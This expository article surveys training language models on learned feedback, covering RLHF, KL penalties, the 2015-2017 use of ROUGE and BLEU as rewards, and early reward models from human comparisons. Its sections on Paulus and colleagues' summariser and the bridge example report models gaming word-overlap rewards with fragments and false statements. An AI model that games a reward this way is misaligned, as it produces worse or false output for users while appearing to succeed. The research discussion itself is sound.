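# Training language models on learned feedback when no metric captures the goal

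## Tasks that people can judge but programs cannot score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that readers can recognise but nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as a good summary, a fitting tone or a helpful answer. Usually, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will choose, and its predictions become the score that the system is trained to increase. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as a response to problems that are hard to specify, many of them control problems at first and text problems only later. Language models have since taken over part of the judging. "Learned feedback" is the broader term for a training signal from a model that has either learned or been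 instructed to judge outputs as people would.

### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.2 as an opening word, "dog" 0.01 after "the", and "barked" 0.1 after "the dog". The three words together then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.0002. In the notation of Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a model ρ gives a sequence of n tokens the probability

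$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

The model writes text by drawing a next token according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating. Given a thousand-word news article to follow with a hundred-word summary, it can summarise the same way, though perhaps badly. Viewed this way, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt.

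The first stage of training, pretraining, raises the probability that the model gives to a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues documents. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a federal deadline and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI had put through further stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

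Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first of those further stages. It continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers or articles with summaries. For each token of an example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Training lowers the total loss, so the model learns to imitate the examples.

Reinforcement learning requires no example outputs. The policy acts, a number called the reward comes back, and training shifts probability towards the actions that earned more. Lambert's illustration is a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It begins by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many trials it comes to heat the room when the room is cold. With a language model the prompt takes the place of the temperature reading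 and the entire response takes the place of the switch, so that the reward usually arrives once, for the response as a whole. The aim is to maximise the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

The expected reward is the average reward r over many repetitions of drawing a prompt x from a collection D and having the policy π write a response y. A policy that earns 1 on 60% of its responses and 0 on the rest has an expected reward of 0.6. The formula does not specify where r comes from, which turned out to be the hard part for language.

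### Three kinds of task

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward r correctly. For example, it can compare the model's answer to an arithmetic problem with the known answer, or run code against tests. A programmatic reward is a score that a fixed program computes from the output. It is called a verifiable reward if it also determines whether the output is correct.

For a second kind of task, a program can compute a score related to quality but cannot measure quality itself. Translation and summarisation are the standard examples. The ROUGE family of scores, for instance, counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) calls such scores "rough proxies" for quality. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) makes the same criticism of BLEU, the equivalent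 for translation, and adds that systems produce degenerate results when they optimise such scores directly.

The third kind of task, which includes tone, stories and conversation, can be judged only by readers. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed the results side by side and asked which was better. Nobody can look up the answer, as they could look up who is president of the United States. Readers also disagree about such judgements. Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the best of four text continuations for positive sentiment, or the best of four summaries. Although they had designed the task together, they agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

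Other papers divide tasks differently. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) sorts them into verifiable and non-verifiable, and counts aesthetics and creativity as non-verifiable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) has three categories, based on what would determine the answer rather than what a program can compute. A task is fully verifiable if the prompt determines the output (arithmetic, formal proofs), ideally verifiable if missing information would determine it (factual questions, medical diagnosis), and unverifiable if the answer depends on taste or culture and so isn't fixed. The first and last categories fit the division used here, but medical diagnosis does not, because more tests might settle a diagnosis that no program can check from the case notes alone.

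Majumdar uses this scheme to derive a ceiling on reliability, defined as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt resolves, and argues that no model of any size can exceed it. He illustrates this with benchmark results. The leading models had similar scores on nearly all the writing benchmarks, mostly well below full marks. On the mathematics benchmarks where they had similar scores, those scores were near perfect. This pattern fits the theory, but harsh or erratic marking of writing would also produce it, so it is weak evidence for a ceiling.

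Real requests often combine requirements that a program can check with ones that people must judge. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft-SVeRL* that many prompts contain several requirements, and a response may meet only some of them. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter, but the quality of the poem is a matter of opinion. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes separate rewards for verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. Rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following, while a model scores non-verifiable tasks by estimating how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference response. The developers also used a model instead of rules to check answers in science and mathematics, although those tasks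 are verifiable.

### Where imitation falls short

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why fine-tuning a model on many good human-written summaries produces output that falls short of what readers want.

First, the training loss weighs all errors alike. Suppose a human-written example summary contains the sentence "The council rejected the plan", and the model gives "rejected" a probability of 0.1. The loss for that token is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, whether the remaining probability is on "refused" and "dismissed" or on "approved". A reader would forgive "refused" or "dismissed" but not "approved", yet the loss depends only on the probability of the word the human author used.

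Training on demonstrations rewards the model for assigning probability to all of them, including the careless ones. If one in ten summaries in the data is sloppy, a model that fits the data perfectly will write a sloppy summary one time in ten. Developers can filter the data, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but filtering requires someone to decide which examples are good.

The remaining cause is the difference between training and use. During fine-tuning the model predicts each token from a human author's preceding words, but in use it predicts from its own. Once it has written something odd, the text it is continuing is unlike any it trained on, so the next token is more likely to be odd too. Slips would add up even without that effect. If each token had an independent one per cent chance of a slip, a passage of a hundred tokens would have only about a 37 per cent chance of containing none.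 Majumdar's analysis suggests that this accumulation harms free-form writing more than code, because words far apart in free-form writing depend on one another. Stiennon and colleagues note that more sophisticated ways of choosing tokens, such as searching for the most likely overall continuation, often help but can cause repetition and other flaws.

Reinforcement learning addresses all three problems. The policy trains on its own output, the reward applies to the whole response, and training can penalize serious errors more than trivial ones if the reward distinguishes them. Low rewards also show the model what to avoid, which good examples alone cannot do. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models to follow street directions given as compass points, such as north and east, then tested them on directions given as left and right. Reinforcement learning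 raised per-step accuracy on the unfamiliar directions from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent. Route-following has right answers, so the experiment compares the two training methods but does not show whether a reward for style would work as well.

Imitation is still necessary because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy already sometimes produces. Lambert stresses that RLHF needs a strong starting point, which supervised fine-tuning usually provides.

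### When judging is cheaper than writing

The case for rewards based on human judgement depends on people being able to judge behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate or define it, and often they can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be written as a function of the robot's sensors, and a robot could score well on a simple formula while ruining the egg. If the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's, nobody can show it how to move either. But anybody can watch two attempts and say which went better. In the paper's experiments, contractors took three to five seconds on average to choose between two clips, each one or two seconds long.

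Comparisons also suit people better than absolute scores do. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to score consistently when the differences were small.

Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an output is easier than producing it. They note an exception when the output is only "yes" or "no", because checking it takes as much work as answering the question. Evaluation typically becomes easier again if the answer must include an explanation, because following an argument is easier than finding one. Judging text can also require more reading than judging video clips, since somebody must read the whole article to judge a summary properly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed four candidates at a time, so that people could judge more options after one reading. People cannot judge some outputs without help. For those, Leike and colleagues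 proposed using already trained systems to help people evaluate, which depends on first succeeding at easier tasks.

Comparison data is still expensive. Lambert puts a smaller commercial contract for it at about $500,000. The method would be impractical if people had to supply every reward themselves. Ziegler and colleagues used two million outputs to train a policy. At five seconds each, one person would need about 2,800 hours to score them, and reading an article takes longer than five seconds.

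The usual workaround is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. People label thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons between responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher number. It can then score millions of responses without further human labeling.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A reward model is dependable only on text that resembles what people labelled. Developers therefore keep the policy close to a fixed starting model, the reference model, and to do so they need a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie. The customary one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy π and its probability under the reference model ρ, then average these logarithms over the outputs of the new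 policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Suppose only two replies are possible, a warm one and a curt one. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives the warm reply 0.9 and the curt reply 0.1. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the policy had not changed. Swapping the roles of the two models gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although many researchers call it one.

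During training, developers subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward. Suppose the warm reply earns 1, the curt reply earns 0, and the multiple is 1. The reference model scores 0.5, with no penalty. A policy that is warm nine times in ten scores 0.9 − 0.37, or 0.53. A policy that is always warm earns the full reward of 1 but loses ln 2, about 0.69, and ends at 0.31, below the reference model it started from. The penalty therefore favours a moderate shift and preserves some variety in the output. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style.

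### Learning the judgement, then optimising it

The basic proposal is to train a reward model on human judgements, then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues proposed this in 2017 for games and simulated robots, and two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a pretrained language model. Leike and colleagues describe the approach as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, so people supply the goal but don't need to know how to reach it.

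They also admit that the scheme depends on the unproven assumption that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough. Lambert calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective", and Stiennon and colleagues say something similar about ROUGE. The proposal replaces a hand-written proxy with one fitted to people's choices, which helps only if the fitted proxy stays closer to those choices than the hand-written one does while a policy is being trained against it.

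## Training on automatic scores, 2015–2017

Between 2015 and 2017, before anyone had fitted a reward to people's choices of text, groups at Facebook, IBM, Google and Salesforce used hand-written proxies such as BLEU and ROUGE as rewards for models that translated, captioned pictures or summarised news. They chose these scores because the field already used them to compare systems, while training by imitation optimised something else. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues objected to this mismatch and to the gap between training and use, which they named exposure bias, and reinforcement learning seemed able to fix both problems.

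### How the scores count words

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that an output shares with a reference text, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers divide the count by the length of the reference (recall), by the length of the output (precision), or combine the two in an F-score. If the output has a words, the reference has b, and m of them match, the F-score is

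$$F = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

Suppose the reference is "The bridge is closed until Friday". A system that falsely writes "The bridge is open until Friday" matches five of the six words and scores 0.83. A system that writes "No one can cross before Friday", which is true, matches only "Friday" and scores 0.17. Counting pairs of adjacent words is worse, since the false sentence scores 0.6 and the true one scores zero.

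BLEU is built on precision. For each length n from one to four, let pₙ be the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty BP that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\right)$$

The sentence about the open bridge has shares of 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0, so their product is zero. BLEU was designed for test sets of thousands of sentences, where a single zero does little harm, but the problem makes it an awkward reward for one sentence. Wu, Schuster and colleagues therefore used a variant called GLEU in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). GLEU pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. Each of the bridge sentences contains 18 such sequences.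 The false sentence shares nine with the reference and scores 0.5, while the true sentence shares one and scores 0.06.

### The REINFORCE update

Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This doesn't work with ROUGE because the score doesn't change smoothly with the parameters (it is not differentiable). If the probability of "open" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the model's most probable sentence stays the same, and so does its score. If the probabilities change enough to make another word the most probable, the score jumps.

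REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the difficulty by differentiating the probability of writing an output and leaving the output's score alone. Write θ for the parameters, p(y) for the probability of output y and r(y) for its reward. The reward of a given output is a fixed number, so only p depends on θ:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)$$

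The last step holds because the gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p. Rewriting the sum this way gives an average over the model's own outputs, which sampling can estimate. So the model samples a summary, a program scores it, and training takes a step, proportional to the score, that makes the summary more probable. Ranzato and colleagues point out that the update at each word has the same form as in imitation, except that the word the model drew replaces the human author's word and the reward scales the step.

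Because the reward is only a multiplier, it can come from any source, so later researchers could replace ROUGE with a reward model without changing the algorithm.

A single sample gives a very noisy estimate, however. ROUGE is never negative, so the plain update pushes up every summary the model happens to write, good or bad, and the better ones pull ahead only over many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. Outputs that score above b become more probable and those below it less. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, set out why this leaves the average update unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the sampled output:

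$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient.

The groups chose b differently. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate the reward from the model's internal state. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 sampled translations. Rennie and colleagues, at IBM, used the score of the model's greedy output, the text it produces by taking the most probable word at every step. They called the method self-critical because a sampled caption gains probability only if it scores higher than the caption the model would currently produce in use.

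In the bridge example, suppose the greedy output is "The bridge is open until Monday", which scores 0.67 on ROUGE-1. If the model then samples the false sentence "The bridge is open until Friday", which scores 0.83, the multiplier is +0.17 and that sentence becomes more probable. If it instead samples the accurate sentence "No one can cross before Friday", the multiplier is −0.50 and that sentence becomes less probable. The algorithm works correctly in both cases, but it trains the model to favor the false sentence over the accurate one.

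Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, also trained on an automatic score, but by a different method. They sampled up to 100 candidate translations of each sentence, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and trained the model to shift probability towards the candidates with better BLEU scores. In their example, three candidates score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected score of 0.50, and changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises it to 0.83.

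### Higher scores, on the chosen metric

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to work. A vocabulary of about 10,000 words allows some 10⁴⁰ ten-word headlines, and a model that starts by choosing words at random almost never writes one worth rewarding. They therefore trained the model by imitation first, then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each text while imitation continued on the rest. They extended the reinforced part step by step until it covered the whole text, and named this schedule MIXER.

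Compared with imitation alone, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 on writing headlines from the first sentence of a news article. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions. These same scores served as the training rewards, and the paper reports no human ratings. In one of the paper's examples, the article says the Greek prime minister warned that the country risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. MIXER's headline begins "greece does not take radical measures", which states the condition as a fact.

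The paper also contains an early sign that the metrics could disagree. On the headline task, the imitation model had a BLEU score of 8.16, the model trained on BLEU scored 9.32, and the model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80. Ranzato and colleagues took this to show how important it is to train on the metric used in testing. It may also mean that at least one metric was tracking headline quality poorly, because if both had tracked it well, a large gain in ROUGE should not have come with a drop of nearly a third in BLEU.

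Rennie and colleagues got mixed results when they trained captioning models on different metrics. Training on CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives more weight to rarer phrases, raised CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3 and also improved BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Training on METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered the other three, CIDEr by more than ten points. Some metrics were evidently better to train on than others, but only readers could judge whether the captions had improved.

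### The summaries that people could not read

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, did ask readers. Working at Salesforce, they trained a summariser on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, paired with summaries averaging 53 tokens. They trained one version by imitation alone, which they called maximum likelihood. Starting from the best imitation model, they trained a second version by self-critical reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third on a weighted mixture of the two losses:

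$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ml}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The lopsided weight mostly compensates for the different sizes of the two losses.

The human evaluation used 100 randomly chosen test articles. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw each article with the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. They scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts). Five people rated each summary.

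| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reinforcement-learning version had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but was the worst by both human measures, and by a wide margin in readability. Paulus and colleagues print an example about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reinforcement-learning summary opens with two good sentences, then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the likelihood version and 44.00 for the mixture.

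The F-score formula may explain such debris. Adding a word to a summary raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching the reference exceeds m/(a+b), which is half the current score. At a score of about 0.4, any word with better than a one-in-five chance of a match raises the expected score, even if it makes the sentence worse. A stricter count, ROUGE-2, did not solve the problem. When Paulus and colleagues used it as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

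Their remedy worked because likelihood training makes human-like word sequences probable, so including it in the loss penalised the fragments. The mixture kept more than half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and its summaries had the highest ratings for both readability and relevance. The size of its lead over plain likelihood training is less certain. In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018) also had five people rate 100 summaries per system, and they reported margins of error of 0.16 to 0.19 for readability. With margins like those, the drop from 6.76 to 4.18 is far beyond chance, but the mixture's lead of 0.28 is borderline.

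The mixture also did not ensure that the summaries were accurate. Its summary of the Button article reads smoothly enough, but it says that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the 11 races concern Nico Rosberg and Lewis Hamilton, and not all of them took place in Bahrain. ROUGE could not detect the error, nothing in likelihood training specifically prevented it, and Paulus and colleagues did not ask the raters to rate accuracy separately.

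The KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used two years later serves the same purpose as the likelihood term but needs no reference texts.

In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) used ROUGE only to train the part of their system that selects sentences from the article. They froze the part that rewrites those sentences so that it could not learn to write less fluent sentences that scored higher.

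Kryściński and colleagues, who included Paulus, addressed a less obvious side effect, copying. In human-written summaries of this news collection, about half of all word pairs do not occur in the article. In one version of their model, the share of such new pairs was 15.25 per cent after likelihood training and fell to 10.9 per cent when they added the ROUGE reward. They then added a second reward for new phrases, which raised the share to 21.89 per cent with little loss of ROUGE. This second hand-written score improved the property it measured, but readers gave the final system 6.35 for readability, below the 6.76 and 6.79 of two earlier systems.

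### What Google's raters saw

Google's translation experiments raised the possibility that a score could improve without readers noticing any difference. Wu and colleagues first trained their system by imitation until it stopped improving, then refined it on a mixture of GLEU reward and likelihood. The average BLEU score of a single model rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French, but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German.

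They then combined eight English–French models into one system and asked people fluent in both languages to rate its translations from 0 to 6. The raters saw four translations of each of 500 sentences, including one by a human translator and one by an older system that assembled stored phrases. Reinforcement learning had raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

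Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match perceived quality. The result is consistent with all three, but it was enough for the team to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that reinforcement learning had brought gains in isolated experiments but that researchers found it difficult to improve on stronger baselines with it.

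In the same comparison, BLEU did well at ranking systems. The older phrase-based system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and an average rating of 3.87. Before reinforcement learning, the neural system led it by 3.35 BLEU points and by 0.59 in the ratings. At that rate, the extra 0.81 BLEU points gained by training on the metric would have added about 0.14 to the rating, but the raters' average did not rise.

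A metric can therefore be useful for comparing systems and still fail as a training target. If a summariser that was not trained on ROUGE shares many words with the reference, it has most likely picked out the same content. Training on ROUGE rewards any overlap, including fragments and copied phrases, so a high score becomes much weaker evidence of quality. ROUGE also had limits for comparing systems. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1, above the likelihood-trained model of Paulus and colleagues. In 2019 Böhm and colleagues measured how closely ROUGE follows human ratings, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues compared it with a reward model as a training target.

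Word overlap can still work in some settings. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU with modern language models, using 889 prompts for which users had chosen between two chatbots' answers. With five model-written references per prompt, BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2 per cent of the time. A large reward model matched them 75.6 or 77.6 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures), and always picking the longer answer matched them 65.1 per cent of the time. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts. Its average score over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and to 45.9 with a reward model, and human evaluators found the two kinds of training about equally good.

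BLEU's agreement with users depended heavily on the quality of the references. With a single reference from a weak model, agreement fell to 60.9 per cent, worse than judging by length. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look quite different. The method therefore needs a good answer to every training prompt before training begins. Chang and colleagues drew their prompts from a pool in which about half of the answers came from language models such as ChatGPT, which had learned from human feedback.

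## The first rewards learned from human judgement, 2017–2019

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used people's comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Over the next two years, groups working on translation, conversation and summarisation tried to base rewards on people's ratings or reactions instead of word overlap. People's labels were often unreliable, and a trained system could start producing text unlike the text people had labelled. Automatic scores had not posed these problems.

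### Learning from pairs of clips

Christiano and colleagues' system ran three processes in parallel. In the first, a policy acted in a game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, a person was shown pairs of short clips of the policy's recent behaviour and, for each pair, picked the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. The third kept retraining the reward model on all the comparisons so far. As the policy changed, people saw clips of its new behaviour, so the reward model continued to learn about the situations the policy was reaching.

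To turn choices into numbers, the reward model used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has a hidden score and that people choose the higher-scoring option more often the wider the gap. If the reward model r̂ gives two clips the total rewards r̂₁ and r̂₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

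$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1} + e^{\hat r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)}}$$

Suppose the totals are 3 and 1. The formula gives the first clip a probability of 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88, of being picked. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13, if the person picks the first clip, and −ln 0.12, about 2.1, if they pick the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

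The prediction depends only on the gap between the two totals, so 103 and 101 give the same prediction as any other totals 2 apart. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them. They also allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This changes the 0.88 in the example to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 0.84, and caps the prediction at 0.95 however wide the gap. Without such a cap, a single mistaken answer on an obvious pair would produce a very large loss.

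### What a few thousand comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the policy. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. With artificial labels that always favoured the clip with more points, the policy came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider but never did on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels usually did about as well as artificial ones or slightly worse. With human labels the policy failed to pass the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the true score, because people gave credit for approaching other cars and the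 game awards points only for overtaking them. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

The method also worked on a task that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. The training used 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, so this result does not show that outsiders could have taught the robot as quickly.

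"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game would take five hours and cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The labels covered less than one per cent of the policy's behaviour.

In one experiment that bears on the later work with text, the artificial labeller supplied either the better clip of each pair or the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much more from the comparisons, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. The artificial labeller never made mistakes, so the advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks did not come from any difficulty people have in giving consistent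 scores.

In the other experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and nobody was labelling the new behaviour that showed what it had missed. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

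### Simulated raters for translation

Translation seemed a natural place to apply human feedback to text, because machine translation websites already invited users to rate the output. A rating scores one translation but doesn't show where the mistakes are or what a better translation would be. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, asked whether a system could learn from so little information if the ratings were also as crude and inconsistent as people's.

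The researchers treated BLEU, computed for single sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, as the rating a perfect expert would give, and distorted it in three ways. They rounded the scores to imitate a scale with only a few grades. They added random noise to imitate disagreement between raters, and matched its size to crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translated sentences. A translation that averaged 50 out of 100 in those ratings could easily receive anything from 20 to 80 from an individual. They also raised the scores to a power to imitate harsh or generous raters. For example, a harsh rater simulated with a power of 4 turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008.

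With undistorted scores, one pass over about 165,000 sentences raised the average sentence BLEU, here on a scale of 100, by 2.82 points for German–English and 1.08 for Chinese–English. Using a scale with six or more grades did not reduce the gain, and even all-or-nothing ratings left a gain of at least a point. Most harsh or generous raters reduced the gain by less than a tenth. Noise did the most damage, removing about 30 per cent of the gain at the level found in the crowd workers' ratings.

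These results were encouraging, but the simulated raters were more reliable than real ones. Their random errors were independent, so they would tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. The harsh and generous raters still ranked every pair of translations correctly. None misunderstood the task or judged something other than the translation. The "expert" was BLEU, so the experiment tested whether a system could learn from a distorted signal, not whether readers would like its translations.

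### Failure on eBay, success with 800 translations

Ratings from real users were less helpful. The online marketplace eBay translated product titles automatically and let shoppers rate the translations from one to five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Julia Kreutzer and her co-authors tried to train on 148,000 of these ratings, about two for each of 69,412 titles, but failed. When the team had experts rate titles too, the rank correlation between the experts' average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The team could not rule out that shoppers had rated the product or their purchase as a whole, or had given false ratings on purpose.

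The same training methods had worked on eBay titles when the ratings were simulated, which suggested that the labels were the cause. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) then studied how to collect ratings that a system could learn from. It used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations by different systems. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and another 14 chose between the two translations of each sentence or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice to check each student's consistency.

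The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also tried standardising the five-point ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. If one student rates three translations 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, their standardised ratings are identical.

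| Labels | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Choices between two translations | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Choosing between two translations had no clear advantage over rating them one at a time. Students were somewhat more consistent with themselves when choosing, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between students was about equally low in both tasks. Comparing was hard when both translations were bad in similar ways, and rating was hard when a long sentence contained one small but essential error. Selecting raters carefully made more difference than the form of the question. Agreement on the standardised ratings rose to 0.51 among the eight most self-consistent raters, but agreement on the choices reached only 0.39 among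 the five most consistent choosers.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained two reward models, one to predict the standardised ratings and one to predict the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. They tested both on new translations by comparing the predicted rewards with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a reference. Better translations need fewer edits, so a good reward model should produce a negative correlation. The rank correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the model trained on choices. Ratings were therefore easier to learn from, the opposite of what Christiano and colleagues had found with robots.

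The conflict is smaller than it looks. Translation ratings on a fixed, standardised scale don't vary wildly in size as the robots' rewards did. Each rating also places a translation on the whole scale, whereas a choice only places it above or below one other translation. The same gap appeared when the researchers replaced the students' judgements with simulated labels based on BLEU, so the students' inconsistency cannot fully explain it.

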